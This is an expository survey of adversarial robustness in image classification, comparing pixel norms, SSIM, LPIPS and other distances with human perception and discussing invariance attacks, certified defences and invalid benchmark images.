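Some norms are better than others at separating noise from a change of class. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for MNIST images of different digits that lie close together, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 were 3.21 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound, gives a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.4, yet people can generally still read the digit. An $\ell_2$ ball large enough to include such noise may therefore include a different digit. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, more than three times the usual bound.

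Goodfellow concedes that uniform noise is a favourable example for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and that $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ can do better on others. Distances between existing images are also an incomplete test, because an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.5 is well below 0.996 but would let an attacker turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

A fixed label allows automatic scoring and sometimes a proof that no attack inside the ball will work. Let $M(x)$ be the margin by which a model's score for the correct label exceeds its score for the runner-up, and suppose that the margin changes by at most $K$ for each unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The model must then be right for every change with

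$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M(x)}{K}$$

Such a proof is usually conservative, because $K$ describes the worst case and the model may withstand much larger changes. Finding the exact limit is harder. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that computing robustness under the standard rules is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness within a norm ball can also serve as a minimum requirement for a defense. This argument works for an attacker who uploads an image file and can set each pixel exactly. It is weaker for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because that person can't adjust every pixel of the camera's picture by a few brightness steps.

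Finally, norms can be defended as part of a toy problem, which was the original intention. Their crudeness as a model of vision is then no objection. But this view implies that defences developed for one kind of small change will help against others, and the experiments on learned distances described below indicate that they often help very little.

### Equal norms, unequal visibility

Many papers rely on a stronger claim, that a norm ball contains the changes people won't notice. A very small ball may well contain only invisible changes, but it leaves out many other invisible changes, such as slight shifts of the image. Enlarging the ball to include them can also let in changes that people do notice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik in which several altered images are equally far from the original in the $\ell_2$ norm, but some of the alterations are subtle and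 others are obvious, so any $\ell_2$ bound that allows the subtle ones also allows the obvious ones.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found 27 that used pixel norms and had over 100 citations each. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

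Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested the assumption on people in 2018, using the $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. According to Sen and colleagues, people could assign different categories to two altered thumbnails that were equally far from the original. This is good evidence against using a norm to keep the label fixed. It is less relevant to whether people notice a change, because they can notice changes much too small to make them mistake the object for something else. The thumbnails, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, were also much smaller than most pictures people look at.

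Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change to an image must be to become just noticeable. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and altered each in ten ways. Some changed a few scattered pixels, some changed a rectangle or the whole image, and two followed adversarial patterns made with the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Participants saw the original, pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step, and stopped when they noticed a difference. They could go back to the original at any time.

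The team recruited 68 experienced online workers and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which an obvious change appeared at a known step. If people's judgements followed a particular norm, all the changes that were just noticeable on the same photograph should have had the same value in that norm. The median values, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, were far apart:

| Norm | Photograph | Change and median norm when just noticeable | Another change to the same photograph |
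|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | Fast gradient sign pattern: 1,068,581 |
| $\ell_2$ | Macaw | PGD pattern: 1,049 | Every pixel: 4,402 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Cat | Box of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 | Box of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 |

The $\ell_0$ norm fails for a simpler reason. Whether people noticed a change to a given set of pixels depended on how strong the change was, but the $\ell_0$ norm counts only how many values change, so it is the same for weak and strong changes to those pixels.

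To rule out every other $p$ at once, the team compared changes that altered the same number of pixel values. If a change alters $s$ values by $a$ each, its norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p=(s\,a^p)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p}$$

If the norm determined when people notice a change, two such changes with the same $s$ would become noticeable at the same strength $a$, whatever $p$ is. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median strength of 37 when the pixels were around the eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered at random, a highly significant difference (p-value $\approx10^{-5}$). Colour also mattered. On the panda, changing all three colours of 96 pixels, also 288 values in total, became noticeable at 31, while changing only the red value of 288 pixels became noticeable at 57.5.

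Changing more of the picture could make the change harder to see. People noticed a change to a large box in the middle of the panda at a mean strength of 6.5, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suggest that this was because the box had a visible boundary against the black-and-white animal.

The study used only three photographs, and each participant decided what counted as noticeable. Watching the change grow may also have made it easier to spot than it would be in a finished image. But none of this plausibly explains a 120-fold difference on the same photograph. The study is strong evidence against using a pixel norm to measure whether people can tell an image from its original, though it provides little evidence about images that people see alone.

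The $\ell_3$ norm fitted best of the measures the team tried, though its values still varied considerably. To compare measures with different scales, the team divided each distance by the original photograph's distance from a black image. Scaling them differently might have made another measure fit best, so the result is a weak reason to adopt the $\ell_3$ norm.

### Structure, transport and flow

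The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images, using each patch's average brightness $\mu$, its standard deviation $\sigma$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ between the two patches:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}$$

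The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The small constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ prevent division by zero, and identical patches score 1.

Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the pattern of a change. Brightening every pixel of a smooth grey patch (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.02) by 8/255 changes only SSIM's brightness factor, and the score is about 0.998. Randomly brightening half the pixels and darkening the others by the same amount gives the same norms, but the score falls to about 0.45 if we leave out the constants. This seems right, since grain on a smooth surface is easier to see than a slight brightening. Yet SSIM failed the same test as the norms, because on the panda its values at the point where people noticed a change differed significantly between the fast gradient sign pattern and a change to the whole image.

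Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if both were piles of sand. Sen and colleagues applied it to the brightness values of the two images:

$$W(x,x')=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(x,x')}\int|a-b|\,d\gamma(a,b)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan that specifies how much to move from brightness $a$ to brightness $b$, and $\Gamma(x,x')$ is the set of all plans that turn one image's brightness distribution into the other's. This version is a poor guide to visibility because the distance between a photograph and a copy with all its pixels shuffled is zero. It also failed the team's test on people.

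Another measure, which Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used for attacks in 2019, depends on how far brightness has to move across the picture to produce the change. Moving a thin white line by ten pixels counts as ten times as large a change as moving it by one. An $\ell_p$ norm is the same for both, because each move changes 64 pixels in a 32 by 32 image.

Xiao and colleagues' spatial attack of 2018, stAdv, changes where pixels are instead of how bright they are. Each pixel $i$ of the altered image takes its value from a point displaced by $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$ in the original. The attacker keeps the result smooth by penalising differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

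$$L_{\text{flow}}=\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j)^2+(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2}$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of pixels next to $i$. Moving the entire picture sideways costs nothing, because all the displacements are equal. The penalty therefore suits someone who wants to avoid visible warping. It doesn't limit how far the picture moves, so it can't stand in for a general measure of visible difference.

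### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

Each of these formulas handles some kinds of change well and others badly. The alternative is to measure the change with a neural network trained to recognise images, on the assumption that it has learned which differences matter. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) builds an attack and a defence on one such measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

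Both images go through the same network, and LPIPS compares the activations, the numbers that each layer computes along the way. Let $\hat g_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$, scaled so that they have length 1 at each position, and let $w_l$ and $h_l$ be the layer's width and height. Joining all the layers into one long vector gives

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

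LPIPS is an $\ell_2$ norm of the change in activations instead of pixels. One version of LPIPS also uses weights fitted to human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the version without weights, which doesn't need that data.

They start from an ideal that nobody can compute, the true perceptual distance $d^*$. Two images are indistinguishable if $d^*(x,x')\le\varepsilon^*$, where the threshold may depend on the image. Their neural perceptual threat model replaces $d^*$ with LPIPS:

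$$A(x)=\{x' : d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}$$

This set is harder to search than a norm ball. In their version of PGD, each step solves a simplified problem in which the activations change linearly. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how the activations respond to each pixel, and $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, the best step of size $\eta$ is

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|(J^+)^\top g\|_2}$$

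where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The step goes further in directions that hardly affect the activations. If $\phi$ returned the pixels unchanged, this would be the ordinary $\ell_2$ step. Computing the step exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates both the step and the projection.

A second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

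$$\max_{x'}\ L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the permitted distance and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an image that fools the model and stays within that distance.

To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, the team showed online workers an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and asked whether the two were the same. The team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

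With AlexNet as the network, the correlation between LPIPS and the share of "different" answers was 0.94. Even an untrained network did better than the $\ell_2$ distance between pixels. But this correlation is between averages for groups of images, and averages usually correlate much more closely than single cases. The result shows that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but not that it can predict whether people will notice the change in an individual image.

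The defence, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains a classifier on the worst images an attack can find within an LPIPS limit:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. To save time, training uses a faster form of LPA that may slightly exceed the limit. In one version of PAT, a fixed AlexNet measures the distance. In the other, which the team calls self-bounded, the classifier in training also supplies the activations for measuring it.

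The experiments below used ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes. The attack limits came from the human study and were chosen to make all the attacks about equally visible. "All five" is the share of images that a model got right under all five attacks listed before it in the table. For comparison, a model with ordinary training got 89.1% of unaltered images right, but 2.4% under recolouring and 0.0% under each of the other attacks.

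| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | stAdv | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

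Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gave little protection against $\ell_2$ or spatial changes, although all of them were about equally visible. This is evidence against the hope that solving the toy problem would solve harder ones. Training against $\ell_2$ changes carried over better, so the failure to transfer is a matter of degree.

PAT used none of the five attacks in training, yet its best model classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks people find equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but widely different $\ell_p$ norms, so a norm ball that covered them all would have to be huge.

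On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet also did better than training on several attacks at once (27.8% against 21.4%) and took about a quarter of the time, but it was less accurate on unaltered images (71.6% against 84.0%). On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT was 16.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training. LPA, the attack that uses the whole LPIPS ball, still reduced the best model's accuracy to 2.4%. PAT therefore provides moderate robustness to more kinds of change, but it is far from solving the problem it was designed to solve.

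### When the measure is itself a neural network

A distance computed by a neural network can itself be unreliable for small changes. It may give a small value for a visible change, which makes an attack look stealthier than it is. It may also give a large value for an invisible change, which excludes that change from the permitted set and makes a defence look safer than it is.

Sen and colleagues report an excessively large value from one of the distances they tried, which was based on the last hidden layer of a network, Inception V3, and fitted the human data poorly. On the macaw, changes that people only just noticed had a median distance of 1.8 when they consisted of scattered red dots, but 13.6 when they followed the PGD pattern. The team had designed that pattern to fool Inception V3, so it disturbed the same network's activations, as one would expect. The result is a good reason not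 to measure an attack with the network it targets, but a weak argument against LPIPS in general, which combines many layers and can use another network.

During self-bounded PAT training, the classifier can change which images count as close, so it might improve its training score by becoming more sensitive to harmless differences, which would shrink the set of permitted images. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their final tests by always measuring distance with a fixed AlexNet. Their human study included images from the two perceptual attacks, which had searched for weaknesses within an LPIPS limit, and these images fitted the overall trend. That is reassuring about the attacks they tried, but an attacker who deliberately looks for visible changes with a small LPIPS distance might still find them.

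R-LPIPS and LipSim are later perceptual distances designed to be robust to adversarial attacks. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, so there is a provable limit on how much a small change to an image can affect the measured distance. But this guarantee covers changes within an $\ell_2$ ball around the image, so it still relies on one of the norms that perceptual distances are meant to replace. It also doesn't show that the measured distance agrees with human judgments.

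Muthukumar and colleagues' 2025 projected displacement threat model measures changes in pixel space but adapts the measure to each image. It uses training images from other classes to identify unsafe directions, in which a large enough change would alter the correct label. A change counts as large if it goes far in one of these directions, so two changes with the same norm can get very different values. This is a better way to keep the label fixed than a norm ball, but it does not measure visibility, since a conspicuous change may not move the image towards another class.

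### Norms and perceptual measures in 2026

Recent papers tend to combine measures instead of replacing norms altogether. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, attack systems that detect deepfakes (realistic images made or altered by AI) and require two things of an altered image:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\ge\tau$$

The SSIM condition can exclude grainy changes that the norm alone would allow. But SSIM has no simple projection, so the attack clips the change to meet the $\ell_\infty$ bound and only penalises a low SSIM score. It may also adjust both $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ while it runs, so anyone comparing it with another attack needs to know the final values, not just the initial ones.

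Perceptual distances can also compare the size of an attack with that of a familiar change. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed images by up to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm to make a model's confidence in its answers misleading. They report that, as measured by LPIPS, the change is about as large as cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. They don't call the attack invisible, since people can see it in a minority of images on close inspection. The comparison gives readers a sense of scale that "8/255" doesn't, even though such a crop would usually change some pixel values by far more than 8/255.

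Other work adds a second limit to the norm itself. Shirian and colleagues start from an ambiguity that the moved edge illustrates: the same $\ell_1$ norm can describe a few large changes or many tiny ones. They limit both the total $B$ and the change to any single value, $c$:

$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c$$

They measure how widely a change is spread by its effective support,

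$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

which is 32 for the moved edge and 1,024 for the faint change to every pixel. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original attack's success. In one comparison on ImageNet, with the total held almost equal, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 to 1,770. An $\ell_1$ bound by itself therefore leaves the appearance of a successful attack largely open. Models trained to resist attacks varied more, and some attacks on them succeeded much less often under a cap.

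In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) set a separate random limit on the change at each location and guide the attack towards the parts of the image to which the model is most sensitive. This increased the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over comparable attacks with the same limits. Because the limits are random, they don't reflect where people look. If people also look at the regions to which the model is most sensitive, as seems to have been true of the cat's eyes, the more successful attack could be easier to notice without exceeding any of its limits.

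Spreading an $\ell_1$ change more widely probably makes it harder to see. For one attack on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance by about 68% and the median distance under DISTS, a similar learned measure, by about 62%. The human thresholds for the cat also support this. People noticed a change in the small box when it totaled about 10,000 brightness steps, but a change covering the large box had to total about 370,000 before they noticed it. But Shirian and colleagues claim only that the measured distortion is lower, and explicitly decline to conclude that people would not notice the change.

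## When a change alters the correct answer

A single added stroke can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Someone who sees only the result has no reason to be suspicious, but the correct answer has changed. Keeping the correct answer is therefore a separate condition from going unnoticed. It matters even when nobody is watching, because a model that reads the altered digit as a 5 has made no error.

### Three tests of success

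Let $o(x)$ be the correct label of an input, which for images usually means the label a careful person would give. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three tests of a successful attack in the literature. Each compares the model's answer to the changed input, $f(x')$, with something different:

| Test | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x')\ne f(x)$, the model's answer to the original |
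| Corrupted instance | $f(x')\ne o(x)$, the correct answer for the original |
| Error region | $f(x')\ne o(x')$, the correct answer for the changed input |

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs from which the attacker can succeed. Under the error-region test it is

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x')\ne o(x')\ \text{for some } x'\in A(x)\big]$$

and the other two risks replace $o(x')$ with $f(x)$ or $o(x)$. Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness as the average distance from a random input to the nearest successful one. Robust accuracy under the standard rules is 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk, because it scores every altered image against the label of its starting input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' success rates for universal perturbations use prediction change.

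To see how the tests differ, suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct answer is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, but the model switches from "negative" to "positive" at 0.1.

| Move | Correct answer | Model's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.05 | Stays positive | Becomes negative | Success | Success | Success |
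| 0.15 to −0.03 | Becomes negative | Becomes negative | Success | Success | Failure |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Stays positive | Becomes positive | Success | Failure | Failure |

Only the first move counts under all three tests. After the second, the model's answer is correct for the number it is shown, but two of the tests still count it as an error. The third move corrects a mistake the model was already making.

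The three tests agree if the model is right about every original input and no permitted change alters the correct answer. If only the second condition holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region tests still agree. If a permitted change can alter the correct answer, even a perfect model can look weak. Suppose the correct answer switches at exactly 0, and the model's answer does too. The model never makes a mistake, so its error-region risk is zero, but the other two tests would count its change of answer between 0.02 and −0.02 as a failure.

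The first two tests can also make a weak model look strong. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of random bits for which the correct answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks two bits, while the learned rule checks those two and 18 others. The model nearly always outputs "no", and changing its output to "yes" means switching on every 0 among the 20 bits, about ten on average, so its prediction-change robustness is about 10. Its corrupted-instance robustness is just under 8. But an attacker can cause an error by switching on whichever of the two relevant bits are 0, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the model still outputs "no". This takes about one change on average, so the error-region robustness is about 1. FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, often produces such overlong rules.

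Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region test as the default, and they used it to prove a limit similar to the one for concentric spheres. If a model is wrong on 1% of random strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker needs to change at most about 117 bits on average to reach an error, whatever the task and model.

But this test requires $o(x')$ for every input the attacker tries. The standard rules reuse the original label instead, which is a reasonable approximation only if the correct label is constant throughout the ball.

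### Changes that the model ignores

If the label isn't constant, an attacker can change the correct answer without changing the model's answer. In the number example, suppose the model switches at −0.1 instead of 0.1, and the attacker moves 0.05 to −0.05. The correct answer becomes "negative", but the model still outputs "positive". This counts as a success only under the error-region test.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, carried out such invariance attacks on MNIST classifiers. The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), with Florian Tramèr as first author. Their 2020 definition has three conditions besides a correctly classified starting input:

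$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad o(x')\ne o(x),\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

The changed image must also show a recognisable digit. Without a bound on the change, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker starting from a picture of an 8 could submit any ordinary digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

A simple defence can make a model ignore such changes. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to black or white before the model classifies the image. Most small changes don't push a pixel across the halfway point, so they have no effect. But an attacker can draw a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on the black background. People see a new digit, but the rounding turns the stroke black before the model classifies the image.

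The automated attack works without querying the model it targets. It takes a test image, say an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, after allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. Suppose the closest is a 3. To keep the $\ell_0$ norm low, the attack groups the pixels that differ substantially into regions and tries changing different combinations of them. A generative model then estimates which result looks most like a 3. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack moves every pixel towards its value in the matching image as far as the bound allows.

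The team showed the results to 40 people, each of whom classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the task itself was easy. The table shows how often the automated attack changed people's answers and, for those images only, how often each of three models gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a defence by Schott and colleagues, and the last column shows a model trained with Madry and colleagues' method against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3.

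| Attack | Images that people relabelled | Undefended model agrees | Binary-ABS agrees | Madry and colleagues' model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 55% | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The relabelling rates may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues give 55% for the $\ell_0$ attack in a table but 48 of 100 images in the text. Only 48 fits their other counts (34 images kept their label and 18 had no consensus). For the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 0.3, they give both 21% and 14 images. The higher figures may include images whose new label was only the most common answer.

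The comparison with an undefended model is also less reliable than it appears in the table. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended model matched people's labels on 54% of the relabelled $\ell_0$ images and none of the $\ell_\infty$ ones, so it was hardly better than the defended models. The middle row has only about 21 relabelled images, so each one shifts the percentage by nearly five points.

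Better evidence comes from a series of models that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way with bounds from 0 to 0.4. The larger the bound, the less often the model agreed with people on the $\ell_\infty$ invariance examples. Even training with a bound of 0.2 made a model more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks of 0.3 or more. The benefits of the training did not extend as far beyond the bound, since a model trained with a bound of 0.3 had very little robustness to ordinary attacks at 0.4.

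### A correct proof about the wrong label

Invariance attacks also affect certified defences. Zhang and colleagues built an MNIST model and proved that, for at least 87% of test images, no $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4 could make it give a label other than the original. On 100 examples that Tramèr and colleagues generated automatically at this bound, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time.

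One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. People relabelled 88% of these, and the certified model agreed with them on 12%. This low agreement follows almost directly from the relabelling, since a model that always keeps the original label must be wrong whenever people change theirs. With the automated attack, people relabelled only 37% of the images. At a bound of 0.3 the gap was much smaller, with 26% relabelled after changes by hand and 21% after the automated attack.

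The proof is mathematically sound. It guarantees that the model's answer will not change, which guarantees correctness only where the correct answer doesn't change either. On MNIST, a bound of 0.4 is evidently too large to ensure that. The attack stays inside the certified ball, so the usual defence that the attacker went outside the stated threat model does not apply.

### Why one bound does not fit every change

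A smaller bound can avoid this problem, but it also leaves out harmless changes that a good model should withstand. Goodfellow's 7 and 9 are 3.21 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, while noise with a norm of 8.4 can leave a digit legible. Training with a bound above 3.21 around the 7 teaches the model to label the 9 as a 7, but training with a bound below 3.21 gives no protection against the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues state this in general terms. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct label. When the distance is misaligned at $x$, some input of the same class lies further away than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. There are then two possibilities:

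- With $\varepsilon\le\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model may still get that more distant input wrong. It is too sensitive.
- With $\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that is robust throughout the ball gives the nearest input of another class the wrong label. It is too invariant.

A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by finding the nearest example. This difficulty applies to LPIPS as much as to pixel norms.

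The argument shows that robustness inside a ball of fixed size is the wrong goal if a model is to be neither too sensitive nor too invariant. It doesn't show that every model must be one or the other, as the word "trade-off" might suggest, because a perfect model would be neither. Letting the bound vary between images would reduce the problem, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others. But even a bound chosen separately for each image can't include the noise and exclude the 9.

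A model can also have both faults at once. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, but had it ignore ten of the coordinates. It was almost always right on random test points. They could make it misclassify points that stayed on the outer sphere by changing mainly the coordinates it used. They could also move points from the inner sphere to the outer one, without changing the model's answer, by changing only the ignored coordinates. A test that checks only for changed answers would miss this second kind of error.

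Training can produce models this invariant without hurting their test scores, which Tramèr and colleagues explain by the way people assemble datasets. MNIST digits are centred and clean, with hardly any images halfway between two digits, so a model can safely ignore changes that would matter elsewhere. The data also contain shortcuts, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 even after $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4, though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. When the team also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an undefended model.

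Photographs pose the same problem, especially when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible. They predicted that the conflict would become apparent on harder datasets once researchers could train strongly robust models for them.

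### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Some evidence of this appeared four years later on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, about three points above the previous record. They measured it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A 2019 model that learned from extra unlabelled images scores 59.53% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences.

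Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much further larger models could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial images of varying quality and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect artificial data, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%. Getting close to it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

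To find out where the last 10% comes from, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled the altered images, marking their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 labelled the altered images as a fourth rater. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

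In 39% of the invalid images (about 284), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The attack had turned a horse, for example, into a fairly clear picture of something else. These cases resemble the move from 0.15 to −0.03. The benchmark counts the model's answer as an error, although it matches what people now see. The other invalid images had no clearly recognisable object, and it is doubtful whether they have a correct label.

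Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The same correction raises average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right. Invalid images therefore explain part of the model's shortfall from a perfect score, but not its gap to people, which stays at about 17 percentage points. About 72% of the images that fooled the model were valid, so its answers on those were wrong.

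The study is too small to settle how many images are invalid, and all three human raters belonged to the research team. Some images may also have been unclear before the attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The raters labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and their average accuracy was about 25% lower on these than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too. The team has put some of the images into an online quiz so that others can add to the evidence.

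The predicted ceiling of about 90% is close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%, but this could be partly a coincidence. The ceiling comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond any existing model. The human estimate is based on images designed to fool one particular model, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that it does not show how people would do if an attacker targeted them. The model's corrected score of 79.49% may also be too high. The raters looked only at images on which the model was marked wrong, so they could not find invariance errors, in which an attacker changes the correct label and the model still gives the old one.

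### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Many changes far outside any usual norm ball don't affect the correct answer. Colour is a good example, because people mostly name objects by their shape. Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness). Their attack adds one amount to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation:

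$$x'_H=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x'_S=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x'_V=x_V$$

The hue wraps around because the colour wheel is a circle. Shifting it by a third of the circle turns pure red into pure green, which changes two of the pixel's three colour values by the full 255 steps. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 allows each value to change by at most eight steps.

The attacker chooses only two numbers, making up to 1,000 random attempts. The first attempt changes only the hue, and later ones allow gradually larger shifts in saturation so that the picture doesn't look more unnatural than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt fooled the network on more than 14% of the images. A network that Madry and colleagues trained to resist small changes did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

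Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a few points. Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object. They report no test with human raters, so the claim that the labels stay the same rests on their own examples and on general findings about how people name objects. The claim seems safe for classes such as "truck" and "ship", but it would not be if the task were to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

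Gilmer and colleagues successfully attacked a defended MNIST model by changing the background or drawing a line across the image. The background changes were so large in every $\ell_p$ norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain other digits. They therefore doubt that better defences under the standard rules would stop this attack.

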